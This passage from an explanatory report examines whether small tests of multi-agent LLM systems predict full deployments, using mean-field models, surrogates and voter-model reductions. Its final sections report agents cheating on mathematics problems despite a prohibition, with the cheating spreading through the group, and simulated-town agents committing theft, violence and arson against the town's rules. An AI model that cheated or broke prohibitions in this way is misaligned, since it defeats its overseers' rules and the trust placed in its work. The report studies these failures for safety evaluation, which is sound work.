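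Banisch and Lima show more generally that a modeller can merge two configurations if swapping some agents turns one into the other without changing how likely any pair is to interact. If every pair is equally likely to interact, any swap is allowed and a simple count is enough. In the voter model, a simple count is exact only in that case. If the purchasing agents worked in two departments of 50, with more contact within departments than between them, the modeller would need a separate count for each department, or 2,601 states. Zeigler, Koertje and Zanni (2024), in *The utility of homomorphism concepts in simulation*, likewise justify merging on the grounds that the components and the connections between them are homogeneous. A planner, a buyer and a critic that work in sequence have different jobs and different connections, so no swap leaves the system unchanged and this method can't merge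 any configurations.

Memory causes a less obvious problem. A hundred copies of one LLM agent are still interchangeable if each agent's whole memory moves with it. A modeller could in principle count how many agents have each possible memory, but there are so many possible memories that this would make the simulation almost no smaller. Leaving memory out would make it much smaller but can break the condition. For example, two agents may both hold the right price today, but only one may have a note from last week that makes it suspicious of the false price.

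Merging also has to suit the behaviour of interest. *Discrete Event Systems Theory for Fast Stochastic Simulation via Tree Expansion* (Zeigler, 2024, preprint) describes a simulation that randomly chooses 0 or 1 at each step, where the modeller only wants the number of 1s. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible histories but only 21 possible totals, so merging histories with equal totals saves a lot of computation. If a 1 stood for an error and the modeller wanted to know how often three errors occur in a row, this wouldn't work, because merging by total discards the order of the 0s and 1s.

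### Mean-field approximation and a spreading error

The purchasing firm can't rely on an exact count, since each of its 100 agents exchanges messages with only 10 others. In such cases, modellers often use a mean-field approximation, which replaces the states of each agent's contacts with the population average. If 30 per cent of all agents hold a false price, the modeller assumes that 3 of every agent's 10 contacts do.

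Suppose, purely for illustration, that an erring agent passes the false price to each contact with probability 0.05 per step, and goes back to the right price with probability 0.2 per step. It stays in error for five steps on average. While errors are rare, it therefore passes the price on about 10 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 2.5 times. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, R. If x is the share of agents in error, the mean-field equation is

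dx/dt = 0.5 × x × (1 − x) − 0.2 × x

where 0.5 is 10 contacts times 0.05. New errors and corrections balance when x = 1 − 1/R = 0.6, so the equation predicts that errors will persist, with about 60 of the 100 agents in error at any time.

In the fully connected test of five agents, each has four contacts and R is 4 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 1. The mean-field equation then predicts that errors die out, and the firm might conclude that false prices correct themselves. An evaluator who noticed the problem could raise the infection probability to 0.125, which restores R to 4 × 0.125 / 0.2 = 2.5.

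This repair fails because chance matters much more in a small group. The effect is easy to calculate if we treat the probabilities as rates, so that only one agent changes at a time. For n fully connected agents with infection rate β and correction rate γ, the average time until a single error and all its copies have gone is

T = Σ (from j = 1 to n) of [1 / (γj)] × Π (from i = 1 to j − 1) of [β(n − i) / γ]

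With five agents and β = 0.05, the terms are 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.47 + 0.09, or about 9 steps. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Group | Infection probability per contact | R | Average duration of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, fully connected | 0.05 | 1 | 9 steps |
| 5 agents, rescaled | 0.125 | 2.5 | 30 steps |
| 11 agents, fully connected | 0.05 | 2.5 | 152 steps |
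| 100 agents, fully connected | 0.00505 | 2.5 | About 80 trillion steps |

R is the same in the last three rows, yet the error lasts 30 steps in one and effectively forever in another. The number of erring agents fluctuates in every group, and the outbreak ends once that number reaches zero. During an outbreak, the share of agents in error typically varies by about √(1/(R × n)). For 100 agents, that is roughly 6 percentage points, so the share is extremely unlikely to fall from 60 per cent to zero by chance. For five agents, it is about 28 points, so ordinary chance variation is enough to end the outbreak.

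The rescaled test is still informative about some behaviours. Under the same assumptions, about 49 per cent of single errors reach all five agents before dying out, and about 60 per cent reach at least 20 agents in the evenly mixed group of 100. The five-agent test would correctly show that a false price can spread widely, but it would give the wrong answer about whether the false price goes away by itself.

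The group of 11 shows how clusters affect the spread of errors. If the firm put 99 of its agents into nine sealed departments of 11, each agent would still have 10 contacts, and the mean-field equation would still predict errors in 60 per cent of agents indefinitely. But an error would stay in the department where it started and last about 152 steps on average. Clusters slow the spread because an erring agent's contacts are often in contact with one another, so many of its messages go to agents that already hold the false price. The firm's real network probably lies between sealed departments and an even mix.

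The mean-field equation also misses rare events because it describes only the average course of an outbreak. With five agents and R equal to 1, it predicts a steady decline, yet about 6 per cent of single errors reach all five agents. With R at 2.5 in a large population, it predicts that a single error will spread widely, yet about 40 per cent of single errors die out early by chance. The approximation becomes accurate as the population grows if the agents mix evenly, each agent's overall exposure stays the same, the outbreak begins with more than a handful of errors, and the modeller studies a fixed period rather than waiting for a very unlikely extinction. A larger population doesn't improve accuracy if the agents still interact only with the same few neighbours.

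All these figures also depend on the assumption that every contact adds the same small risk, however many others already agree. LLM agents may respond quite differently when ten colleagues agree than when one does, so their response to group size has to be measured in experiments.

### Adding a shared memory

Now suppose that the agents also share a file of supplier prices, and one of them has saved the false price there. An agent with the right price adopts the false one from the file with probability 0.01 per step. Someone notices the entry and deletes it with probability 0.02 per step. The file can restart an outbreak after every agent has gone back to the right price, much as an empty file in the AI Village sustained the belief in a list that didn't exist.

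In the deployment, 100 agents read the file, so on average about one agent per step picks up the false price. The chance that at least one agent picks it up before the entry disappears is 1 / (1 + 0.02), or 98 per cent. In the test, only five agents read the file, so the chance is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02), or 71 per cent. Raising the infection probability between contacts to 0.125 doesn't change that chance, because the error no longer needs a contact to spread.

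The evaluator could also rescale the file by raising each agent's chance of adopting the false price from 0.01 to 0.2. The chance of a restart in the test is then 98 per cent, as in the deployment. But an agent with the right price adopts the false one from the file after 5 steps on average, rather than the deployment's 100. If the false entry stayed in place and the agents had no other contact, it would keep about 50 per cent of the test agents in error, compared with about 5 per cent of the deployed ones. A test with a different number of agents can't match both the chance of a restart and the share in error, because the first depends on the combined risk to all the agents and the second on the risk to each one.

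The file also breaks the condition for merging states. When no agent is in error, nothing more will happen if the file is clean, but another outbreak is almost certain if it contains the false price. A model that tracks only the number of erring agents merges these two situations into one state. If the agents mix evenly, adding a yes-or-no variable for the file fixes this and raises the number of states from 101 to 202. The fix is harder when the file has many entries or when agents remember what they have read.

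### Agreement after an intervention

A model can match undisturbed runs and still get a safeguard's effect wrong, as with the scripted buyers that never split an order. Suppose the firm observes that 60 per cent of its agents are in error. In one model, the errors come from the contacts described above. In another, contacts have no effect, and each agent with the right price adopts a false one from a permanently false file with probability 0.3 per step. New errors and corrections again balance at 60 per cent, since 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so both models fit the firm's observation. If the firm cuts each agent's contacts from 10 to 4, the contact model predicts that errors will die out, and the file model predicts no change. If the firm cleans the file instead, the predictions reverse.

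To be useful here, a reduced model must agree with the detailed model after a deliberate change as well as in undisturbed runs, a property called interventional consistency. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise by describing both simulations as structural causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and from chance. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values.

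Let P(i) be the distribution of the detailed model's results after intervention *i*, and h(P(i)) the distribution of those results after simplification. A second map, ω, assigns each intervention in the detailed model a corresponding intervention in the reduced one, whose results have the distribution Q(ω(i)). The abstraction is exact if, for every intervention in a stated set,

h(P(i)) = Q(ω(i))

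This closely resembles the condition for a homomorphism, but here intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then making the corresponding intervention. The condition covers only the stated set of interventions, so a model can be exact for changes in the number of contacts and wrong about the effect of cleaning the file.

Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, use this theory to train surrogates, which are cheap models that stand in for an expensive simulation. An exact match is usually too much to ask, so they define an abstraction error:

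error = average over interventions *i* of D[h(P(i)), Q(ω(i))]

D measures how far apart two distributions are. Here it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are the same. The user chooses the simplification h and how much weight each intervention gets in the average. Training a surrogate involves drawing interventions at random, running the detailed simulation under each one and simplifying the results. The training procedure then adjusts both the surrogate and the map ω to make those results as probable as possible under the surrogate.

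They tested this on a simulated epidemic in which each agent occupies a square on a grid. A susceptible agent can catch the disease from its four neighbours, an infected one recovers with some probability, and a recovered one eventually becomes susceptible again. A lockdown starting between steps 5 and 10 stops transmission for about five steps. The surrogates represent only the number of agents in each of the three conditions. One is a mean-field approximation, the standard equations for an average population. Another is a neural network, and the third feeds the output of the equations into a network.

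Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate once on runs that included lockdowns and once on runs without any. They call the second kind "observational", but as Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) concede in a footnote to an earlier version, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, that label isn't quite right. Those runs also varied the infection and recovery rates and the number of people infected at the start. The comparison is therefore between surrogates that had and hadn't encountered the particular policy they would later have to predict. These are the median squared errors over five repeats, on a scale where only the relative sizes matter here:

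| Surrogate | Lockdowns in test, lockdowns in training | Lockdowns in test, none in training | No lockdowns in test, lockdowns in training | No lockdowns in test or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 8.15 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 4.36 |
| Neural network | 3.48 | 49.4 | 4.13 | 2.95 |
| Equations and network | 3.35 | 18.5 | 3.59 | 2.52 |

When the test included lockdowns, the surrogates trained without them had errors between about 3 and 14 times as large. An evaluator who looked only at undisturbed runs would not have seen this. Among the surrogates trained without lockdowns, the neural network predicted undisturbed runs better than the equations did, but its error was more than twice as large when the test included lockdowns.

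Some of the mistakes would have changed a decision. In the detailed simulation, every lockdown reduced infections compared with none, so "no lockdown" should have ranked last. The neural network trained without lockdowns did not rank it last in any of five repeats, and ranked it best in one. In another example, the combined surrogate predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. None of the surrogates trained with lockdowns ranked "no lockdown" best, although the equations failed to rank it last in two of five repeats.

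Training with lockdowns made the surrogates less accurate in undisturbed runs. Dyer and colleagues call the loss minor, which seems fair for the two surrogates that contain a network, but the error of the one that uses only equations more than quadrupled. The equations assume even mixing, while infection on the grid spreads only between neighbours. Without a network to correct for this, they apparently couldn't fit runs both with and without lockdowns well.

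### What interventional training can't guarantee

A low average error can hide a large error for one intervention. If a surrogate is perfect for 99 safeguards and has a divergence of 1 for the hundredth, its average error is only 0.01. Earlier work on causal abstraction by Beckers and colleagues used the worst case instead, but Dyer and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to minimise and lets policymakers give more weight to the interventions they care about. They do prove that the probability of drawing an intervention with a divergence of at least ε is no more than the average cross-entropy divided by ε. Cross-entropy measures how improbable the simulation's results are under the surrogate, and it includes the simulation's own randomness. In their experiment the average was about 2,000 even for the best surrogate, so for any divergence smaller than that, the limit is above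 1 and rules nothing out.

For safety, the worst case often matters more. A firm that compares 20 safeguards and adopts the one that looks best may well pick one whose benefit the surrogate overestimates. An attacker deliberately looks for weak points. The firm should at least run its chosen safeguard in the detailed simulation before relying on it.

The larger difficulty is that the method needs a detailed simulation that people already trust. It trains the surrogate to match that simulation rather than the real deployment, so if the simulation leaves out the shared file, even a perfectly trained surrogate will leave out the file's effects. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2024) describes another method, which learns simpler causal models from interventions, but its data also come from simulations. The purchasing firm has no trusted simulation of 100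 interacting agents, and before launch it has no deployment to intervene in.

It could build a simulation of all 100 agents and check whether the five-agent test agrees with it under each safeguard. That would answer the useful but narrower question of whether cutting the number of agents changes the result while the invented suppliers and managers stay the same. It would also take a lot of computation. Dyer and colleagues generated 1,000 runs of their epidemic for each kind of training, which is manageable when every agent follows a few simple rules. With 100 LLM agents and 50 steps per run, 1,000 runs would require 5 million agent decisions, each needing at least one call to a language model.

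## Experiments that shrink a detailed model and compare the two

Checking a small simulation against a full one takes far fewer resources when the agents follow simple rules. A group of physicists and social scientists has done this with simulated voters. They built a detailed model based on evidence, as KIDS recommends, then a simpler model of that model, then a third that they could partly solve with equations. According to *Some Results of the SCID project*, a summary of the work, modellers may drop anything as long as the simpler model still matches the significant results of the more complex one.

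### A detailed model of why people vote

The detailed model began as 54 "causal stories", each tracing one reason why somebody might or might not vote. Its agents live on a grid in households copied from a 1992 British survey. They grow up, find work, form couples, move house and die, and they mostly befriend agents like themselves. When two agents talk about politics, the listener may become more interested and start more conversations later. A speaker who thinks voting is a duty can also pass that belief on. Agents who hold this belief vote unless something like illness or a new baby stops them. An agent gets into the habit of voting after three elections in a row and loses it after missing two in a row.

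Edmonds, Fieldhouse and Lessard-Phillips (2016), in *Cascade or echo chamber?*, used this model to estimate how far the effects of a campaign to get people to vote spread beyond those it targets. They argue that the effects spread less than researchers had thought, but can last for years through habit and greater interest in politics. Edmonds, Lessard-Phillips and Fieldhouse (2015), in *A Complex Model of Voter Turnout*, describe the model as explanatory. They took its many parameters from data, or say they could have, and didn't adjust them to make the output fit.

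### What the reduced model lost

The detailed model in *Staged Models for Interdisciplinary Research* (Lafuerza, Dyson and colleagues, 2016) was too complicated for anyone to understand completely, so the researchers studied it as if it were a natural phenomenon. They measured its output, guessed which parts mattered and tested their guesses with simpler models.

The reduced model has no political parties, so agents no longer consider whether voting got them what they wanted. It has no children, and new agents arrive as 18-year-olds. A single age-dependent probability replaces illness, new babies and other obstacles to voting. The population stays fixed at 480. The model also has no social network, so any agent can talk to any other.

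The main output to match was voter turnout at different settings of an "influence rate", which scales how often agents start conversations. The team ran both models 25 times at each of ten settings. At low influence rates, turnout was about 20 per cent in the reduced model and somewhat higher in the detailed one. At high rates, it was roughly 80 per cent in both.

The models disagreed in between, where the detailed model gave intermediate turnout and the reduced model was bistable. Runs of the reduced model with the same settings and starting conditions could end with either high or low turnout by chance. Anyone relying on the reduced model would have warned of a sudden switch that the detailed model didn't show.

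Lafuerza and colleagues suspected the missing network. They put the agents into fully linked households of one to eight people and then redirected 12 per cent of the links to agents elsewhere, which left each agent with 3.5 contacts on average. This removed the bistability but created a new discrepancy, so they tried two more changes:

| Version of the reduced model | Turnout compared with the detailed model |
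|---|---|
| No network | Similar at the extremes, but bistable in between |
| Household network | No longer bistable, but too low at high influence rates |
| Household network, with 15 per cent of long-range links moved each year | Higher, and sometimes too high |
| Household network, with newcomers arriving as whole households | Lower than with the household network alone |
| Household network with both changes | Close at every influence rate tested |

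How newcomers arrive matters because about half the adult agents come from outside the simulation. Newcomers with little interest in politics stay uninterested if they arrive as a household, because they talk mostly to one another. If they arrive one at a time, they join established households and pick up their neighbours' interest.

The quality of the final match is harder to judge, because Lafuerza and colleagues show it in graphs and set no tolerance in advance. They also chose the extra mechanisms after seeing where the reduced model went wrong, then judged the result on the same output. But every mechanism they added was already in the detailed model, and they took most of the numbers directly from it.

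Their best evidence comes from a different test, in which the reduced model correctly predicted the effect of a deliberate change. Giving agents many more contacts in the reduced model brought the bistability back, and when the team then added links to the detailed model, it could become bistable too. The surrogates trained without lockdowns failed to make this kind of prediction.

The team discovered the high and low regimes only by exploring the reduced model, which ran about 1,000 times faster than the detailed one. Some of that speedup may come from the programming language, since the reduced model was in C and the detailed one in NetLogo. Near the transition between regimes, a few more conversations can raise turnout a great deal, while far from it the same effort may do very little. A campaign tested at only one influence rate could therefore look very effective or useless, depending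 on the rate.

The purchasing firm's five-agent test, in which every agent can talk to every other, makes the same simplification as the version with no network. If the agents also talk more about a price once they are convinced of it, the test could show sudden all-or-nothing agreement where the deployment would show a gradual drift.

### A version simple enough to solve

In *Simplification and analysis of a model of social interaction in voting*, Lafuerza, Dyson and colleagues (2016) simplified the model in three more ways to find out where the bistability came from. They merged an agent's interest and its remembered conversations into a single number, applied the same rules to agents with no interest as to everyone else, and stopped voting from affecting how much agents talk.

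The team compared this solvable model with the reduced model over 25 runs of 200 years at each of ten influence rates. The solvable model produced nearly the same number of conversations but slightly lower turnout. Turnout was lower partly because the solvable model treated uninterested agents differently, and partly because an obstacle stopped 13.9 per cent of willing voters of any age, compared with 7.7 per cent of those aged 75 or under in the reduced model. A willing voter therefore avoided obstacles in three consecutive elections about 64 per cent of the time instead of 79 per cent, so fewer agents formed the habit of voting. The team confirmed this explanation by putting the details back and running the simulations again.

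The solvable model leads to one central equation:

λ = (K / γ) × g(λ)

Here λ is the average interest that agents have gained from conversations, K is the influence rate, and γ is the rate at which gained interest fades, about 0.2 per year. The function g(λ) is the average number of conversations an agent starts per opportunity when the average gain is λ. The solutions to the equation are the levels of gained interest at which conversations replace interest exactly as fast as it fades.

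Suppose K is 6 and no agent has any interest of its own. In the team's standard settings, such an agent starts no conversations until its interest reaches 6. It then starts about 0.32 per opportunity, and about 0.79 once its interest reaches 9. The equation balances when λ is 0, about 5 or about 24. If average interest is below 5, it fades faster than conversations renew it, and the population goes quiet. If it is above 5, it climbs towards 24. A population that starts near 5 can end up in either state.

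With a realistic mix of agents, the equation predicts two stable outcomes for influence rates between 2.8 and 10.4, but the simulations showed them only between about 4 and 9. Lafuerza and colleagues suspect that chance can push the population out of the quiet state at rates where that state is still stable in the equation.

The equation also shows that bistability requires agents to respond sharply once their interest passes some level, to be fairly similar, and to be affected much more by social influence than by their initial interest. The team expects bistability to be uncommon in real systems because real populations are varied. A hundred copies of one purchasing agent vary much less than the people in a town, so that expectation gives the firm little reassurance.

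The solvable model closely matches the reduced model *without* a network, which is the version that was wrong about the detailed model at intermediate influence rates. It therefore explains the false bistability very well but would forecast the detailed model's turnout poorly at those rates. Errors can compound across a chain of models even when each step is sound. If each step may be wrong by a factor of two, two steps may be wrong by a factor of four.

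### Docking, and how much agreement a claim needs

Axtell and colleagues used a stricter standard for a match when they compared Sugarscape with Axelrod's model of culture, an exercise they called "docking". The results were statistically indistinguishable in 11 of 12 comparisons. The other comparison, with 400 agents, also matched once they made Sugarscape choose the next agent the way Axelrod's model does. The average number of cultural regions then rose to 14.8, close enough to Axelrod's 16.25 to pass the test.

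The work took about 60 hours, not counting the writing, even though Axelrod's model is very simple. His written description was ambiguous in several places, and the two sides had to meet to settle what it meant. Two months later Axtell noticed another difference. In Axelrod's model the active agent copies its neighbour, while in Sugarscape the neighbour copies the active agent. This changes how often agents at the edge of the grid are influenced, because they have fewer neighbours.

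Axtell and colleagues' three standards (identical numbers, indistinguishable distributions, and the same relations between variables) suit different safety claims. Identical numbers are the right standard when a firm has only rewritten its software, for instance to make a scripted supplier run faster, and can replay the same random choices, because any difference is then a bug.

To claim that false prices will reach 20 agents in fewer than 1 per cent of weeks, the firm needs the two models' distributions to agree. To claim that more contacts make false prices spread further, it needs only the same relation between contacts and errors in both models, over the range of contacts it might choose. Claims about safeguards also require the same relation in both models, with the safeguard on and with it off. If the firm wants to say how much a safeguard helps, the distributions have to agree in both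 conditions. The firm can show that a failure is possible even if the two models don't agree at all.

"Indistinguishable" can still be a weak standard for rare failures. With 40 runs of each model, the test that Axtell and colleagues used on population size detects a difference only if the share of runs below some value differs by more than about 30 percentage points. Most agents could end up in error in 12 of one model's 40 runs and in none of the other's, and the models could still pass the test. A firm that cares about a particular failure should compare how often it occurs in each model, which takes many more runs. It would need about 2,300 runs of each model to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

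### How a rule for equal tags changed a conclusion

A detail smaller than the order of turns can decide the result. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt a model of cooperation that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. Each of its 100 agents has a tag, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. When an agent meets another, it donates if their tags differ by no more than its own tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the receiver's by 1. Agents with higher scores tend to leave more offspring, which inherit their tags and tolerances, with occasional mutations. Riolo and colleagues concluded that agents can cooperate by helping those with sufficiently similar tags, even if nobody returns a favour.

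Edmonds and Hales made two independent versions of the model, which agreed with each other but not always with the original. When each agent had two chances to donate per generation, the published donation rate was 4.3 per cent, while both new versions gave 42.6 per cent. The rates differed because the published description omitted the rule for ties. To decide who reproduces, the model compares an agent with another chosen at random and favours the higher score. The new versions broke ties at random. When Edmonds and Hales let the agent being considered win every tie, the rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

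With three or more chances to donate, the tie rule made almost no difference, and all the versions agreed closely. But they also shared an assumption that turned out to matter much more. These are the donation rates with three chances per generation:

| Version | Donation rate |
|---|---|
| Published model | 73.6% |
| Rebuilt model, ties broken at random | 73.7% |
| Donate only if the difference in tags is strictly *less* than the tolerance | 0.0% |
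| Tolerance fixed at zero for everyone, ties broken at random | 75.3% |
| Slight random variation in tags at reproduction, ties broken at random | 4.0% |

Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance still has to donate to any agent whose tag is identical to its own. Offspring usually inherit their parent's tag unchanged, so the population fills with groups of identical agents that are forced to help one another. Changing "no larger than" to "less than" in the rule removes that obligation, and cooperation disappears. Slightly varying the inherited tags breaks up the identical groups and has nearly the same effect.

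The zero-tolerance row needs a qualification. When the agent being considered wins ties, the rule that reproduces the published figures, fixing tolerance at zero also eliminates donation. But Edmonds and Hales counted the donations between agents with different tags and found almost none in any case. They therefore narrowed the conclusion considerably, from donation between "sufficiently similar" agents to compulsory donation between agents with *identical* tags, in situations where groups of them can copy themselves exactly.

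Three programs had agreed on a donation rate of about 74 per cent, but Edmonds and Hales had to change the rule for equal tags to discover that the result depended on it. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, also found that they could reverse the results of Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms by running it for longer, slightly changing some parameters or changing some arbitrary assumptions.

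The firm's approval rule has the same kind of boundary. Suppose the real system requires approval for orders *above* $10,000, but the mock system requires it for orders of $10,000 *or more*. An agent's order for exactly $10,000 would then be stopped in the test but go through in the deployment.

### When both models share a mistake

Like surrogate training, all these experiments compare one program with another, so they can't show that either model matches the world. Axtell and colleagues likewise didn't regard docking as a replacement for checking models against reality.

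In the voter models, a conversation can make the listener more interested in politics but never less. Lafuerza and colleagues cite some evidence for this assumption and acknowledge that their finding about newcomers depends on it. If real conversations often put people off politics, both models would be wrong in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

A reduced model can also reproduce programming errors in the detailed model. Lafuerza and colleagues varied the influence rate in their comparison, and they cite the first version of the detailed model, which had a bug that scaled the effect of that rate. The second version fixed the bug. If they also ran the first version, then the more closely their reduced model matched it, the more closely it reproduced the bug.

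## Experiments that vary the number, mix and connections of AI agents

The voter models could all be wrong about political conversation in the same way, because the modellers had to write rules for how people respond to one another. Researchers studying LLM agents can run the language models themselves instead of writing such rules, and can change one feature of the population at a time.

### The number of agents

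Some of the simplest experiments use a naming game. Two agents meet, each picks a word from a list, and both do better if the words match. After many meetings in changing pairs, a population can settle on one word. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that a population of LLM agents may favour a particular word even though the agents show no preference at their first meeting. It traces this bias to the different memories agents build up as they interact. The bias persisted when the prompt and the labels changed, and also appeared in models without fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

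A calculation with invented numbers shows how a small test could miss such a bias. Suppose purchasing agents each start with a random choice between suppliers A and B, then try to agree. When two agents disagree, the one that chose A switches with probability 0.52 and the one that chose B with probability 0.48. The number choosing B therefore rises by one in 27 per cent of disagreements (0.52²) and falls by one in 23 per cent (0.48²). A group of five ends up unanimously choosing B about 58 per cent of the time, and a group of 100 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Forty runs of the five-agent test would typically split about 23 to 17 in favour of B, which could easily happen without any bias.

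*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports 1,000 runs at different population sizes for Llama 3.1 70B, with agents choosing between "less" and "more". With that many runs, a 58 to 42 split would be easy to distinguish from an even one. The paper also examines how population size affects the collective bias and the time to consensus in GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

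A larger group can also fail to agree at all. De Marzo, Castellano and García, in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), studied agents that choose between two opinions after seeing what the others think. If we count one opinion as +1 and the other as −1, and call the group's average *m*, the probability that an agent adopts the first opinion is

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of the group hold the first opinion, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 1.5, each agent adopts that opinion with probability 0.65, and the majority grows. If β is 0.8, the probability is 0.58, and the majority shrinks towards an even split. In a large group, the change between these two outcomes occurs at β = 1.

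De Marzo and colleagues found that β can fall as the group grows. They define the critical group size as the size at which β reaches the dividing line. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), which re-examines their results, this was about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B. For more capable models, De Marzo and colleagues could show only that the critical size was at least roughly 1,000 agents, because those models still reached consensus in the largest groups tested.

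A firm using 100 agents like Llama 3 70B, all reading one another's opinions, could therefore see five agents reach consensus in a test when the full deployment would not. With one of the more capable models, 100 agents would be well below the limit, and consensus in the small test would correctly predict consensus in the deployment. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the firm would have to measure β for its own model.

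*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the critical size to a limit of perception, where an agent responds less to the same 60–40 split as the group grows. If the agent judged proportions equally well in groups of any size, β would be constant and there would be no critical size. If this explanation is right, the number of opinions each agent sees may matter more than the size of the population. The purchasing agents have 10 contacts each, so a test in which every agent sees 10 opinions might measure β correctly with far fewer than 100 agents. However, that test wouldn't show how opinions spread across the whole network.

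Trends in efficiency can also reverse as teams grow. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text teams of software agents processed while developing applications. The amount per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. This result concerns efficiency rather than safety, but someone who tested only teams of two to eight agents would have predicted that the amount would keep falling.

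Some collective failures have so far been reported only for one group size. Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematics problems to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions not to cheat. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter, some agents learned to cheat anyway, the cheating suddenly spread, and other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. This is good evidence that cheating can spread through a swarm despite a prohibition. Without matching runs of 5 or 20 agents, we can't tell whether it would also have spread in a smaller group.

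### Who communicates with whom

Letting agents communicate doesn't necessarily bring them closer to agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compared agents that could communicate with the whole group, only with their neighbours, or not at all. The agents had competing preferences, and the study measured agreement by the size of the largest group that made the same choice.

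The open-source models mostly failed to reach consensus without global communication. For most of them, the largest agreeing group was smaller on average when neighbours could talk than when nobody could. With local communication, the models often did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did significantly worse. One exception, Llama 3 8B, had a clear preference for red, which its agents may have passed on to their neighbours.

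The firm's test with five agents in one shared chat resembles the global condition, while its deployment, where each of 100 agents has 10 contacts, is closer to the local one. If the firm's model behaved like most of those open-source models, the agents would agree in the test but split into fragmented groups in the deployment. That fragmentation would be reassuring if the firm feared that a false price would spread through the whole deployment, but not if it relied on the agents to agree on a correction.

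How much each agent reads can also determine whether a group settles on the truth. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studies networks in which each agent reads only some of the others' messages. This is likely in practice because of the cost of reading and because context windows limit how much text a model can process at once. The aim is to use prior measurements of single agents to predict the smallest initial share of correct agents from which the group will reach the truth.

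Suppose each purchasing agent reads five messages in every round from other agents chosen at random. If it accepts whichever price the majority supports, a large population that starts 80 per cent correct will be 94 per cent correct after one round. But suppose the false price comes with a persuasive explanation, and an agent accepts the correct price only if at least four of the five messages support it. The share of correct agents then falls from 80 per cent to 74, 61, 35 and 5 per cent over four rounds. Under this rule, the group recovers only if it starts more than about 87 per cent correct, so a test starting at 90 per cent would make the system look safe even though it would converge on the false price from 80 per cent.

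This approach could save a lot of computation, because measuring one agent's responses thousands of times takes less than running thousands of groups. It works only if the single-agent measurements cover the situations that arise in the group. An agent with no history may respond differently from one that has already argued about the price for an hour, as the naming game suggests.

The arrangement of agents also affects performance on ordinary tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations across six benchmarks and three families of language models, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. It tested five arrangements: a single agent, and groups of agents that worked independently, reported to a coordinator, communicated as peers, or combined these methods. More capable models did better on average under all five, but no arrangement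 suited every task, and performance fell when the coordination was poorly matched to the task.

But average performance can hide how errors are distributed. Suppose a firm has 100 independent purchasing agents, each with a 5 per cent chance of placing a wrong order in each round. About five orders will be wrong on average, and 20 or more will be wrong about once in ten million rounds. The firm then adds a coordinator that catches 80 per cent of these errors but sends every agent the same false price in 1 per cent of rounds. The average falls to about two wrong orders, but all 100 orders are wrong about once in every hundred rounds. An evaluator who counted only the average number of errors would prefer the coordinator, but the firm might not, because it is worried about 20 or more agents acting on the same false price.

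### Mixed populations

A small share of AI agents can affect a group differently from a large one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and LLM agents played a game that required them to develop shared descriptions. AI agents made up 0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75 per cent of each group. At 12.5 per cent, the measure of consensus was 8 per cent higher than in all-human groups. Intermediate shares disrupted consensus because neither side fully adapted to the other. At high shares, the people moved towards the agents' language.

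The increase at 12.5 per cent was statistically clear, but its explanation is less certain. The agents seemed to adapt to the people more than the people adapted to them, but this comparison involved only three agents and wasn't statistically significant. Still, a company that saw better agreement after adding one agent to a team of seven people shouldn't expect the same from a team of four agents and four people.

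*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the New York company Emergence AI, is the most detailed comparison of uniform and mixed populations of AI agents outside research on pricing. Five simulated towns, each with ten agents, ran for 15 days. The agents had jobs, persistent memories and more than 120 tools, and could vote to change their town's rules. They needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

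Four towns each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. Press reports mostly used the crime counts from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary. The paper by Akkil and colleagues also gives the unchecked output of a language model that looked for violations in every logged action:

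| Town | Crimes in the company's summary | Unchecked flags in the paper | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 | 10 |
| Grok | 183 | 414 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 | 3 |

The flag counts are higher because they also include failed attempts, suspected lies and agents' later mentions of their crimes. Some press figures cover only part of a total. For example, Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* gives 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts in the Gemini town. The remaining 65 of the 683 crimes were presumably thefts.

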